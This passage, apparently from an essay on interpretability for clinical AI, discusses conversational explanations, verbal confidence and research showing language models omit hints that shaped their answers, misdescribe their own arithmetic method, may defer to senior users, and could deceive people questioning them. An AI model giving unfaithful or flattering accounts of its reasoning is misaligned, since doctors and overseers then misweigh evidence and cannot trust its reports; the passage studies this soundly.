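Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a cooperative model. A deceptive one could mislead the person, and even an honest conversation may miss important behavior. They therefore consider inspective methods a better choice for safety-critical uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals. This is a serious restriction for hospitals. A diagnostic aid can be dangerous without being deceptive, but a conversation with it might still help a doctor understand what it can and can't do. Kim and colleagues also mention that a model's picture of its user may change its behavior in subtle, unwanted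 ways. For example, a model that has identified a user as a senior specialist might contradict them less often.

They suggest that researchers could catch some deception by talking to a model while altering its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. If the researchers disabled the part that detects a certain symptom, an honest explanation should change accordingly. This would require tools for finding that part, and a doctor couldn't do it during a consultation.

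It is also hard to test whether such conversations work. Two doctors will ask different questions, and a language model may respond differently to small changes in wording, so no two people receive the same explanation. Kim and colleagues propose using language models in place of people for some tests, but consider it essential to measure results on the final task, such as whether people find a model's faults faster. They also want people to gain understanding for its own sake, which a test of diagnoses alone would miss. But explanations could score well on a test of understanding without improving anyone's decisions.

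A private conversation also leaves colleagues with nothing to inspect. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which people can check and improve. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that interpreting a model often meant comparing different people's ideas of how it worked. The people who build a model, those who look for its faults and those who use it had to negotiate a shared understanding, which also built trust between them. Most of the interviewees were data scientists or engineers, so the findings mainly reflect the builders' view. They still suggest that a doctor who learns something about a model in conversation needs a way, such as a written summary, to pass it on to the people who can change the model.

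### Confidence and reasons in words

A language model can give a doctor an estimate and a reason in the same sentence, and an error in either can lead them to combine their evidence incorrectly. Suppose the model's evidence supports a 40% risk of the illness, but it describes the illness as "quite possible" and the doctor takes this to mean 60%. The doctor will infer that the evidence multiplies the odds of illness by 13.5 instead of 6. After adding the patient's history, the doctor will arrive at a risk of 82% instead of the correct 67%.

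In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

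That last result is encouraging because it shows that people can use expressions of doubt when they correspond to something real. But the participants weren't professionals answering questions in their own field. A specialist might pay less attention to length and more to content, or might be just as impressed by a long argument in familiar terms.

A false reason can do as much damage as a misread estimate. Suppose the patient's history was in the notes the model received, so its estimate of 40% already includes it. The laboratory result multiplied the odds by 2 and the history multiplied them by 3. If the model attributes its estimate to the laboratory result alone, the doctor will count the history again and arrive at 67% instead of the correct 40%.

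In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models leave out things that influenced their answers. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that suggested a particular answer. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning also tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so length makes people more confident in an explanation but doesn't show that the explanation is honest. Newer models have replaced both of these, and their rates may differ. In a hospital, a hint could be a colleague's tentative diagnosis in the notes, which a model might adopt and then justify with a list of symptoms.

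A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Their tracing tools capture only part of what a model computes, but the process they revealed here was quite unlike the one the model described.

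A model's stated reason can be useful to a doctor even if it isn't what led the model to its recommendation. If a language model recommends a different antibiotic and cites the patient's poor kidney function, the doctor can check the kidney results and judge the argument as they would a colleague's, without knowing what caused the recommendation. The cause matters when the doctor wants to know whether to expect good advice for the next patient, or whether the model has already taken the patient's history into account.

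The hospital can test the model's account of how it used the history by removing the history from the notes and running the model again, much as LIME removes words. If the model used only the laboratory result, the estimate should stay at 40%. If the history tripled the odds, the estimate should fall to about 18%. Since a language model's answers can vary from run to run, the hospital would need to repeat the comparison several times and on more than one patient before relying on the result.
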